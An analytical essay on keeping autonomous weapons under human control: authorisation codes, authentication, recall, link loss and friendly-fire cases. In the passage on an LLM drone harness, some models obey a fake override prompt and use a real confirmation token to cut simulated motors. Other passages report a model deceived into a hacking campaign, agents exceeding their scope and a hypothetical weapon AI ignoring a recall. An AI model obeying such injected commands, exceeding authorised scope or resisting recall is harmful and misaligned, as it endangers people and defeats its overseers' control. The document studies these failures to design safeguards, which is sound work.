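Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders approve attacks beforehand in a document called an advance control directive. It is a military version of the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. The military directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions and parameters that the commander authorises. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, divide responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer, and list the records the weapon must keep.

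The preparation matters more than the signature. Commanders would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would run slowly enough for people to follow each decision of a system that reacts in fractions of a second, and fast enough to hold their attention during an underwater drone's long, uneventful voyage. Devitt also applies a rule from medical consent to authorisation. A commander who sees only part of the relevant facts has not really authorised the mission, just as a patient who signs on the basis of misleading information has not really consented.

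An obvious objection to advance consent is that circumstances change after someone gives it. Devitt acknowledges this problem, citing medical research that found little connection between advance care directives and the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that patients did not imagine when they signed. War is even less predictable because the enemy is trying to upset the plan. Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a narrow set of functions and cannot change their minds about what was agreed.

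Narrow functions help because a commander can foresee more of what a simple weapon will do. A weapon's inability to depart from its instructions is less reassuring, because it will carry out an instruction that is out of date. In Devitt's scheme, the weapon also compares what it senses with the baseline in the directive, which is a better safeguard. Designers could make it stop when the two differ too much. But this catches only changes that sensors can detect, and a boat's radar cannot detect that a ceasefire has been signed.

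The medical comparison also fails because patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander who signs for a weapon puts other people at risk, such as the ferry passengers in the strait, without their consent. Devitt accepts that commanders are not in the same position as patients, though commanders may face legal liability and lasting distress if the weapon does harm.

### A checklist on paper or a rule on the device

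Deveraux puts most of the safeguards into planning. A trained and certified staff would work through a checklist of routes, engagement areas, time without contact and permitted targets, and a commander at the right level would approve the launch. That might be a division or joint task force commander for weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, or a brigade or even battalion commander for less controversial ones. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define it, and Deveraux wants official policy to state that a lawful planning process of this kind is enough.

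The Lieber Institute expects more of the weapon, which would have to detect bystanders and cancel attacks by itself. If a fishing boat drifted close to the patrol boat's target, Deveraux's process could already be complete, but under the Lieber Institute's approach the patrol boat would still have to check its surroundings before firing.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture turns the mission plan into software. Planners draft the plan in the ordinary military format and pair paragraphs with rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. A dedicated chip inside the vehicle holds some of the rules. It checks each manoeuvre before it happens and blocks any that falls outside the rules, even without a radio link. Headquarters applies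 other rules to the records the vehicle sends back after it regains contact. If the vehicle stays out of contact, its authority lapses at limits set in the plan. The plan can also require two officers, such as a commander and a legal adviser, to approve certain types of attack.

A separate chip could stop a patrol boat whose main software had gone wrong, which a checklist ashore could not do. The chip offers less protection against mistaken identity, because if it relies on the boat's own camera to identify a contact, it will repeat the camera's errors.

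There is little evidence for the scheme so far. Blycha and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional rescue drone in the mountains and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also admit that rules don't constrain behaviour their drafters forgot to cover. In their example, an AI agent running an online business stays under its spending limit and deals only with approved partners, but misleads its customers because no rule requires honesty. Checklists and target lists have the same weakness.

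### The patrol boat under weapons tight

Suppose that someone has fired at a coastguard launch near the strait, and the officer ashore sends out the patrol boat for the night under weapons tight. The code covers only the machine gun. The boat may fire at a vessel when all seven of these conditions hold (the numbers, like the case, are invented):

1. The time is between 22:00 and 02:00, and nobody has withdrawn the code.
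2. The boat and the contact are both inside a marked area that ends one mile short of the disputed line.
3. The camera is within two kilometres of the contact, and for 20 seconds both camera and radar have classified it as one of the neighbour's missile boats with a score of at least 0.95.
4. Within the past five minutes, the boat's sensors have recorded the contact firing at the boat or at a vessel on a list of friends.
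5. No other vessel or swimmer is within 500 metres of the contact or in the line of fire.
6. The boat has made fewer than two attacks on this patrol.
7. The contact has not stopped or signalled surrender, and the boat's sensors are working.

Three vessels enter the area during the night. All three are far from other traffic.

| Condition | Fast ferry in heavy rain | Missile boat firing at a coastguard launch | Missile boat on a routine patrol |
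|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time and code | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Area | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Type | Met, by mistake | Met | Met, after the boat moves closer |
| 4. Hostile act | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 5. Surroundings | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Number of attacks | Met | Met | Met |
| 7. No reason to stop | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Holds fire | May fire | Holds fire |

The rain degrades both the camera and the radar, so checking one against the other does not save the ferry. The ferry survives because the officer also limited the boat to attacking vessels that have fired at someone, and the ferry has not. Limits on type, time and area alone would have allowed the boat to attack it.

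The boat fires a burst at the second vessel, whose engines stop. Condition 7 no longer holds, so the boat stops firing. Its software cannot determine whether the crew are surrendering or repairing the engines to resume the fight. The officer decided in advance that the boat should hold fire when this was unclear, accepting some danger to the launch.

The boat detects the third vessel five kilometres away, too far for the camera to meet condition 3, so it turns and approaches at 35 knots in the dark with its gun trained on the target. The officer required a code for following a vessel closely, but defined that as staying within 500 metres for more than five minutes, so the boat needs no code for this approach. At two kilometres the software recognises a missile boat that has not fired at anyone, so it holds fire, and the log shows no breach of any rule.

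The captain of the missile boat cannot read the log. To the captain, an armed boat with nobody on board appears to be starting an attack, in water that the captain's government regards as its own. The strict identification rule, which the officer wrote to prevent mistakes, brought the patrol boat this close. The officer could add a rule that limits how fast and how near the patrol boat may approach a warship that has not fired. Some contacts would then remain unidentified, and the officer would have to foresee the problem before launch. Without such a rule, the captain may fire first in what looks like self-defence. That shot would satisfy condition 4, and the patrol boat may then fire back with all seven conditions met.

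## Issuing, withdrawing and restoring a code

The first of the patrol boat's seven conditions was a valid code. The message that carries the code also carries the other six conditions, so an adversary who forged a message could change all six, for instance by moving the marked area into the ferry lane. The boat's software must therefore verify that each code is genuine, current and meant for this boat, and stop acting on a code once it expires or the officer withdraws it.

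### Issuing the code

At 21:30 the officer ashore prepares a short message for the night's patrol. It names the boat, the weapon and the conditions, is valid from 22:00 to 02:00, and carries the serial number 41. If the message did not name the boat, an adversary could record it and send it to another boat. The serial number lets the boat recognise a second copy of the message.

Armed forces often require two people to release their most dangerous weapons, as the US Air Force did with its Minuteman crews. Software can enforce the same rule by having the boat accept a code only after two officers have each approved it on a separate device. An officer who is disturbed, bribed or under threat then cannot release the weapon alone. The rule does less to prevent honest mistakes, because both officers usually see the same radar picture and the second may approve simply because the first has.

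A rule that requires two officers works only when both are available. If each is available 95 per cent of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both are available only about 90 per cent of the time. Accepting any two of three officers raises this to more than 99 per cent, but gives a thief three devices to choose from.

### Checking that a message is genuine

The usual check is a message authentication code, for which NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, a page from the American government's standards institute, lists three approved methods. On the patrol boat such a code would work like this:

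1. Before the patrol, someone loads the same secret key into the officer's computer and the boat.
2. The officer's computer runs the message and the key through a mathematical function, which produces a string of ones and zeros called a tag.
3. The computer sends the message and the tag, but never the key.
4. The boat runs the same function on the message it has received and compares its own tag with the one that arrived.

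If someone has changed 02:00 to 06:00 on the way, the two tags differ and the boat discards the message.

The function is usually built on a hash, which turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length. A draft standard that NIST published in June 2024 sets out a version called HMAC, which hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the result together with the key again. The second pass prevents an attack that a single pass would allow with some hash functions, in which an adversary who has seen one valid tag computes another for the same message with extra text at the end, such as a second patrol area.

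An adversary without the key can only guess the tag. A tag of n bits has 2^n possible values, so the chance of success is the number of guesses divided by 2^n. An adversary making 1,000 guesses a second makes 3.6 million in an hour.

| Length of tag | Possible values | Chance of a forgery within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | About 4.3 billion | About 8 in 10,000 |
| 48 bits | About 280 trillion | About 1 in 78 million |
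| 64 bits | About 18 million trillion | About 2 in 10 trillion |

The chance of success against one boat is eight in 10,000, but an adversary who attacked 1,000 drones in this way, each with its own key, would have a better than even chance of getting at least one forged order accepted.

The NIST draft sets a minimum of 32 bits and calls for a careful risk analysis before anyone uses fewer than 64. It also requires designers who shorten their tags to set a maximum number of failed attempts, after which the key must go out of use. With a limit of 1,000 failures, an adversary would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of guessing a 32-bit tag, but could also send 1,000 wrong tags in a second and cut the boat off from its own officer. A 64-bit tag adds only four bytes to each message and lets designers set the limit so high that nobody could reach it during a patrol.

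Forgers may find it easier to use a link that doesn't require authentication. MAVLink is the standard message format for open-source drones, and its *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional 48-bit tag. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, records that MAVLink does not require authentication by default. On a drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, anyone who can reach an unprotected link can send any command, including one that opens direct access to the drone's computer. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency, lists the defence industry among the sectors affected. That does not show that any particular weapon flies unprotected, but parts designed for civilian drones are also used in military ones.

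According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, a drone on the strictest signing setting still accepts every message if no key has been loaded. A unit that checked only the setting could therefore conclude that its drones were safe when none of them were.

### Old messages and old permissions

An adversary who cannot forge a code can still record a genuine one and transmit it again later, which is called a replay attack. For example, a permission to fire sent on Tuesday would still carry a correct tag if it were sent again on Wednesday. To prevent this, MAVLink adds a timestamp, in steps of ten microseconds, to each message before computing the tag. The drone discards a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

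This works only if the clock is right. A PX4 drone saves the time when someone shuts it down properly, but most people just pull out the battery. After a restart, the saved time is then typically when someone last loaded a key, so the drone might accept messages that an adversary has recorded since. The patrol boat could avoid this by writing each code's serial number to permanent memory before acting on the code. After using number 41, it would reject any further copy of that code, whatever its clock showed.

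Each code also needs an expiry time, because the judgement behind a recent message can be hours out of date. Suppose the officer sends the boat a ten-minute code every five minutes. If the link broke, the boat would lose its permission to fire after five to ten minutes, and some breaks last half an hour. A four-hour code would outlast all of these breaks. But if the officer sent one at 22:00, the two governments agreed a ceasefire at 22:15 and the link then failed, the boat could fire until 02:00, lawfully only in the sense that the log would show a valid code.

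The officer can set different periods for different actions. Permission to follow a vessel closely might last an hour and permission to fire at one only five minutes, since a mistaken pursuit usually does less harm. An adversary might try to extend a code by transmitting false satellite signals that set the boat's clock back. A timer that counts from the code's arrival and that no outside signal can reset would still end the permission.

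### When an enemy captures the drone

A drone that can check a tag holds the same key that is used to make one. PX4 keeps this key in a file on a removable memory card, and anyone who has the card can read the file. If all the drones in a fleet share a key, anyone who captures one can send valid orders to the others.

Replacing the key takes time. One edition of the PX4 manual allows a new key only over a USB cable. Another allows it by radio, but not while the vehicle is armed (able to run its motors). Under either rule, drones already in the air would keep accepting the captor's orders until they landed.

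Digital signatures avoid most of this problem. The officer signs each order with a private key that never leaves the shore, and the boats carry only a matching public key, which can only check signatures. An enemy who takes a boat apart learns nothing that would help to command the others. The enemy could still remove the checks from that boat, or use its reporting key to send false reports ashore, so the officer would have to cancel that key as well.

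Signatures also make it easier to establish who gave an order. As NIST points out, a message authentication code cannot prove to a third party who wrote a message, because both ends hold the same key. So an investigator who found an order to fire in the boat's memory could not rule out that the boat's faulty software had produced it. If two officers had each signed the order, the investigator could tell whose keys were used.

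Someone ashore must also decide when to treat a silent boat as captured. The boat may have sunk, its antenna may have iced up, or an enemy may have taken it. If headquarters cancels the boat's keys after ten minutes of silence, bad weather will cause cancellations several times a week, and crews will have to go out and load new keys. A limit of an hour would spare them most of that work, but would give a captor an hour to use the keys.

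### Confirming a dangerous command

A valid code permits the boat to act, but something must still give the command to act at a particular moment. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a second check on such commands in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Their program, first published in January 2026 and since revised, lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fly small civilian drones. Because such a model can make things up or be tricked, the program treats it as an untrusted commander.

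If the model sends a command to cut the motors, the program replies with a one-time token and a plain statement of what the command will do. The program cuts the motors only if the model sends the command again with the token before a short time limit runs out. Overriding a safety setting in flight and erasing all the flight logs require the same steps.

Emergency landing and return to the launch point need no token, and the program never limits how often the model may send these commands. Wrongly delaying a landing may crash the drone, while wrongly allowing one usually only loses some time. A wrongly allowed motor command, however, brings the drone down, and nobody can take it back. For the same reason, when the drone's position reports are missing or out of date, the program still accepts commands to land, hold or return but rejects commands to take off or start a new flight.

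Ramos Silva and Burke found that their emergency stop broke their own rule. One of its settings cut the motors without a token, although the ordinary command to cut the motors required one. They have since fixed this. The mistake is easy to make because "emergency stop" sounds safe, and weapon designers would benefit from sorting commands by what they physically do.

On the patrol boat, "stop firing" clearly belongs with the commands that need no token. "Return home" is less clear, because an adversary would want to send the boat away. Even for a landing, the drone program checks that the request comes from an authenticated user and skips only the second step.

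In 29 test cases, the program dealt correctly with forged, expired and reused tokens, and with tokens issued for a different command, among other attacks. Ramos Silva and Burke stress that they wrote these tests themselves and ran them on a simulator, so the result doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who tries something the tests didn't cover.

In another test, the researchers gave language models a message that claimed to override all safety instructions and supplied a "pre-approved" authorisation code. It told the models to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and wipe the flight logs. The program rejected the invented code and the climb every time. However, some models kept trying, obtained a genuine token through the normal procedure, and sent it back to cut the simulated drone's motors. They could do this because the token came in the same reply as the warning, where they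 could read it.

The fixed limits on height, speed and area held throughout. In a separate set of 110 trials, the models received orders to fly 50 kilometres away, but no drone left its permitted zone. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a commander that simply complies with the procedure must face a second step through another channel. They have not yet built this step. For the patrol boat, it would mean sending the token to the officer's own device, where the boat's software could not read it.

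### Why the check must sit outside the AI model

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made a broader case for separation in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He starts from an incident that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state had falsely told an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work in a hacking campaign aimed at about thirty organisations. The model's own restraint failed because it depended on information that the attackers could supply. In 2026 leading AI developers disclosed further cases in which their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

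Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control, to make the binding check when the system is about to act. On the patrol boat, the AI could propose to fire, but a separate chip, like the one in Blycha and colleagues' scheme, would control the firing circuit. The chip would abort the firing if valid permission did not arrive within a fixed period. An enemy might still fool the AI about what it was looking at, but no argument or false instruction given to it would change the expiry time stored on the chip.

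The chip's requirements would be stricter for actions with higher stakes. Oktenli would let a system gather more data or change position on its own, because such mistakes are usually reversible, but would require a person to approve a strike near protected civilian buildings. He also keeps the model's internal safeguards as a first layer, since they may stop a bad action before it reaches the chip.

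Air forces already use a comparable arrangement to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as the best-known example of runtime assurance, in which a safety system monitors another system and takes control when necessary. The comparison is limited because it is much easier to define when an aircraft is about to hit the ground than when a weapon is about to hit the wrong boat.

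Speed is a weak objection to separate checks of this kind. In the drone program, the checks on each command typically took about 0.12 milliseconds. Waiting for a person takes far longer, but that delay comes from involving a person and would be the same wherever the check was.

### Recalling the weapon

A recall code is an authenticated order to stop an attack or return. It can end a permission before its expiry time, which matters most if the officer realises the permission was a mistake. It works only if the message arrives, unlike positive control, under which bombers turned back by default.

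A forged recall would lose the coastal state a night's patrol, but a recall that came too late could kill a ferry's passengers, so the state could reasonably require two officers to issue a code but let either of them withdraw it. The shore station should repeat the recall until the boat confirms it, and the confirmation needs a tag too. Without one, an adversary could block the recall and send a false confirmation, and the officer would wrongly report to the government that the boat had stood down.

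Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the officer sends permission number 41 over a slow radio, then sends recall number 42 by satellite, and the recall arrives first. MAVLink compares timestamps separately for each link, so a permission that arrived by radio 40 seconds later could pass MAVLink's test for old messages. The boat needs a rule across all its links that once it has accepted number 42, it never acts on number 41.

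*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a scenario in which a weapon receives a recall but does not obey it. Commanders recall the weapon after tension eases, but its AI has the goal to "defend at all costs", treats the recall as contrary to that goal and carries on. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper reports no real case. It could happen only if the AI that pursues the mission also decides whether to obey the recall. On an armed boat, a chip could cut power to the gun when a valid recall arrives, whatever the AI decides. The AI would still steer the boat, however, and an armed boat that stays in disputed water after a recall is dangerous even when it cannot fire.

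### What to do when the link fails

The boat needs an instruction to follow when its link goes silent. Its designers can have it stop, return, or continue within limits. Neither the boat nor the officer can quickly tell jamming from bad weather, so the same instruction has to cover both. An adversary who learns the instruction can trigger it at will by jamming the link.

| Response | In bad weather | What an adversary gains by jamming |
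|---|---|---|
| Stop using force and hold position | The boat waits, and may drift or run low on fuel | A motionless boat that is easy to pass, board or steal |
| Return to base | The state loses part of a patrol | An empty strait, and a boat on a predictable course home |
| Continue within limits | The patrol goes on | A weapon that nobody can supervise or recall until its code expires |

Civilian drones usually hold position or return to the launch point if the link fails, according to Ramos Silva and Burke, who rely on the autopilot to do one or the other. This makes sense for an aircraft whose main danger is a crash. But if a navy had every uncrewed boat do the same, its neighbour could clear the strait of them by jamming their links.

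Ramos Silva and Burke also tested letting a drone continue its mission after losing contact. In their simulation, a drone flying a 37.8-minute survey carried on through four minutes without contact because its whole route was stored on board. The route was fixed in advance, so the drone had no new decisions to make. Military drones mostly use autonomy in a similarly narrow way, according to an article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a security affairs website. They use it to navigate through jamming or to guide themselves over the last part of an attack, and rarely to choose the target. Jamming during such an attack prevents the operator from calling it off, but does not cause the software to choose the target.

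The Cipher Brief also argues that in a mass drone attack, waiting for a person to approve every interception can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. The same reasoning applies to the patrol boat's missile defences. If the boat's link broke, its permission to shoot down incoming missiles could remain valid while its permission to fire at vessels ended.

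Ukrainian and Russian forces have partly avoided the dilemma by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect these drones, according to *Speed and Risk* (2026), an article on wartime adaptation in Ukraine. The cable must be long enough and stay unbroken, so the drones suit a short attack better than a four-hour patrol among ferries and fishing nets.

### Losing permission at once, regaining it slowly

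Links, satellite signals and clear camera images often return after being lost. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, published in August 2026, Oktenli argued that military planners had thought about when a weapon should lose permission but had neglected when it should get permission back.

His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It is flying within limits that a commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a single good position report arrives, or the link comes back for a moment. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission immediately, although most of the problems remain.

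Near the threshold, permission may switch on and off many times a minute, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". A thermostat can avoid a similar problem by turning the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, instead of switching it both ways at 20. Oktenli proposes a comparable gap for weapons ("Contract immediately, but recover deliberately"), with one threshold for withdrawing permission and a stricter one for restoring it.

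The proposal has four parts. Before the weapon enters service, its designers list the evidence that each kind of action requires. Navigating might require only a rough estimate of the weapon's position, while an attack might require working sensors, a stable track of the target, a reliable position estimate and contact with an operator. Lawyers and commanders can review the list in advance, since an attack would happen too fast for them to do so.

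When a required piece of evidence fails, the permission that depends on it ends at once. It returns only after the evidence has been good for long enough, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. One clean camera frame should not restore permission after thirty seconds of corrupted ones. Oktenli declines to set a single waiting time, because a gun defending against a mass attack needs permission back sooner than a munition flying near civilians.

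Oktenli also ties each restored permission to the evidence it was based on. If the target track, the position, the software version or the rules change before the weapon fires, the permission no longer applies. Suppose the patrol boat is tracking a missile boat that has fired on the coastguard. The missile boat passes behind a ferry, and eight seconds later the radar picks up a vessel on the far side. An ordinary permission might carry over to that vessel. Under Oktenli's rule, the patrol boat would need a new permission, and it would hold fire if the vessel turned out to be the ferry.

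Finally, he wants testers to attack the recovery process as hard as they attack the sensors, and to record which actions the weapon could take at each moment. He thinks American policy already requires most of the necessary tests but does not name this record as a standard measurement.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents that work on computers. An agent halts when its authority becomes undefined and may resume only after a recovery process has made it possible to construct that authority again.

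### Does jamming then create a sanctuary?

Oktenli acknowledges the objection that an adversary who knows a weapon loses permission when it cannot see clearly will jam it continuously and be safe for as long as the jamming lasts.

He replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming. The weapon would still be unable to see clearly but would be free to fire anyway. He argues that designers should instead decide beforehand what the weapon may still do in bad conditions. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or move to a better position. It might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors still agreed about them, while other kinds would need outside confirmation. The adversary would then have to defeat each source of evidence separately.

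He adds that rapid recovery would help the adversary too. Short bursts of interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to trace. If a single good reading restored full permission, an adversary could use such bursts to influence when the weapon could fire.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants permissions to stay the same under jamming, but part of the sanctuary remains. A patrol boat that can only watch and report will not stop a landing force, and if its radio is jammed it cannot report either. This matters less if the coastal state has crewed ships or aircraft nearby, because a continuous jammer gives away its position and they can go and find it. A state that has replaced its crewed ships with uncrewed boats has a worse problem, and will be tempted to loosen the rules. Oktenli's article gives no test results, so readers cannot tell from it how large the sanctuary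 would be in practice.

### How much clean evidence is enough

The length of the wait makes an enormous difference. Suppose the boat checks its link ten times a second, and each check has a 0.3 chance of being clean, regardless of the others. If one clean check restores permission, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 checks, which takes a third of a second. The chance that ten particular checks are all clean is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6 in a million. For a chance p that each check is clean, the average number of checks before n clean ones in a row is

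(1 − pⁿ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

With p at 0.3 and n at 10, the formula gives about 242,000 checks, or 6.7 hours. It also gives the other waits in the table.

| Clean checks needed in a row | Average wait if 30 in 100 are clean | Average wait if 95 in 100 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | 6.7 hours | 1.3 seconds |

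The ten-in-a-row rule delays the boat's permission by about a second on a good link, but on a bad link it withholds permission for longer than the four-hour patrol.

The calculation fails against a jammer who chooses when to stop. Suppose the neighbour's navy jams the link for 2.3 seconds, pauses for one second, and repeats. About 30 checks in 100 are still clean, but they now come ten in a row during each pause, so the boat regains permission every 3.3 seconds. The average of 6.7 hours holds only if each check is independent of the one before, and a jammer can prevent that. If the boat required 100 clean checks, the jammer would only need to pause for ten seconds. Even without an adversary, heavy rain and high waves tend to block a signal in long stretches, so the real wait may be much shorter than the calculated one.

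An adversary might want the patrol boat to regain permission to fire in order to cause an incident. The neighbour could jam the patrol boat's link while its own missile boat slipped away, leave a decoy or a fishing boat in its place, and then let the link recover just long enough to restore permission. If the patrol boat fired, the neighbour could publicise the wreckage.

A much longer wait would help in a different way. If the boat needed a clean link for ten minutes before rearming, the jammer would have to leave the officer in contact for that long, which is enough time to look at the cameras and send a recall. But every passing squall would also disarm the boat for ten minutes afterwards.

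Better still, the boat can require a new code before it fires at a vessel again. A jammer can restore a clean signal by switching off, and it can block a new code from the officer, but it cannot produce one with a valid tag. The patrol boat could resume tracking after one second of clean signal and resume following vessels closely after a minute, but it would need code number 43 to fire. The officer would send that code only after seeing what was now in front of the gun.

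## Call signs and identification signals

Before the officer sends code number 43, someone must identify the vessel in front of the gun. The coastal state's own ships can prove who they are with a shared key. A ferry or a foreign warship does not have that key, so the armed boat must rely on signals that anyone can send and any rules the two navies have agreed for using them.

### Challenge and reply

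Identification friend or foe (IFF) handles the easier problem of recognising one's own side. The encrypted version works roughly like this:

1. Before a mission, crews load the same secret key into the interrogator, a transmitter that works alongside the radar, and into the transponder of every friendly aircraft. The key is good for a fixed period, often a day.
2. When the radar picks up an aircraft, the interrogator sends it a burst of coded pulses.
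3. The transponder checks that the challenge is genuine, works out the reply and sends it.
4. If the reply is right, the operator's screen marks the aircraft as a friend. If the reply is wrong or missing, the aircraft stays "unknown".

A missile battery under weapons tight holds fire on an unknown aircraft, but one under weapons free may shoot.

If an aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) key expires, the aircraft stops replying to identification signals and its own side may fire at it, often before the crew notices anything wrong. An expired authorisation code has the opposite effect, because it stops the patrol boat from firing.

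Suppose that 95 of 100 aircraft are friendly, with identification equipment that fails 2 per cent of the time, and the other 5 are enemies that never reply. On average, 1.9 friendly aircraft and 5 enemies will be silent. If a battery fired at every silent aircraft, about 28 per cent of its targets (1.9 ÷ 6.9) would be friendly.

| Situation | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Friends among silent aircraft |
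|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of friends' sets fail, 5 enemies | 1.9 | 5 | 28% |
| 10% of friends' sets fail, 5 enemies | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
| 2% of friends' sets fail, 1 enemy | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| The battery's own interrogator fails, 5 enemies | 95 | 5 | 95% |

A second check would help a great deal if it failed independently of the first. If friendly aircraft also reported their positions over a data link that missed one aircraft in 20, only about 0.1 friendly aircraft would fail both checks on average, making up 2 per cent of all aircraft that failed both. In practice the two systems often share a ship, a power supply or an overworked crew, so they can fail together.

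### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a loss of power without any warning to the crew.

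The battery challenged the aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot software had classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The board found the criteria for that classification, which covered missiles from all over the world, far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had no direct link to their headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

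On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot. The system had also classified this aircraft as a missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war and that exercises had already revealed the problem. It also found Patriot's operation too automatic and wanted operators to have more control. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, the inquiries found failures on all sides.

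Although the missing reply did not cause the software to classify the Tornado as a missile, a reply would have corrected the error, and the crew had no other way to correct it in the time they had.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the Aegis system, was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at the carrier group. The cruiser fired missiles at two of the carrier's own Super Hornets as they returned to land. The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

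Navy investigators found that the cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off in several ways, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It sometimes displayed stale replies and sometimes failed to display encrypted ones, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Observers on board believed every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew then identified the first as an anti-ship missile.

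The cruiser's orders seem to have resembled weapons free. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, says that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", and that IFF is usually the last check before they fire. If so, the crew's situation matched the bottom row of the table, but they thought it matched the top one. Because the cruiser's own IFF was broken, the lack of an IFF reply from an aircraft approaching the carrier was no evidence that it was hostile.

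The investigators held the captain responsible and found that his decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. The Navy relieved him the following month. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shooting to a lack of joint training and the failure of others on the cruiser to speak up forcefully. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the rest of the group.

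The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders understood what was happening too late to use it. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Navy officials later said that the IFF software problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

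### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, local time, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM gave no cause and said that an investigation was under way. In September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). This settles how the losses are classified but does not explain what went wrong.

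Unofficial reports blame a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF, so it is still unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot did not recognise the F-15Es. An IFF set may have been broken, the allies may not have shared a key, or the pilot may never have sent a challenge. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage in which the Kuwaiti jet appears close enough for its pilot to identify at least one F-15E by eye. If the footage is genuine, visual identification failed as well as IFF.

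### What silence should mean to software

In both the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, people fired after a machine had given them wrong information. An autonomous weapon would fire on such information with no person involved. Its designers can at least prevent it from treating other contacts as hostile because its own interrogator is broken. The patrol boat could challenge a friendly transponder on shore once a minute. If that transponder stopped replying, the boat would disregard other contacts' failure to reply until somebody had found the fault. This test would have been useful on the Gettysburg, but it would not have saved the Tornado, whose own transponder had failed.

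Crews near hostile territory may also switch off their IFF sets deliberately, because any transmission can help an enemy find the sender. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos, which triggered the IFF sets of German aircraft and homed in on the replies. American fighters later used the same method against North Vietnamese MiGs. Encrypted transponders make this much harder because they answer only genuine challenges, but an enemy may still detect those answers. The 2 per cent in the worked example could therefore be far too low.

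### Rules for meeting an adversary

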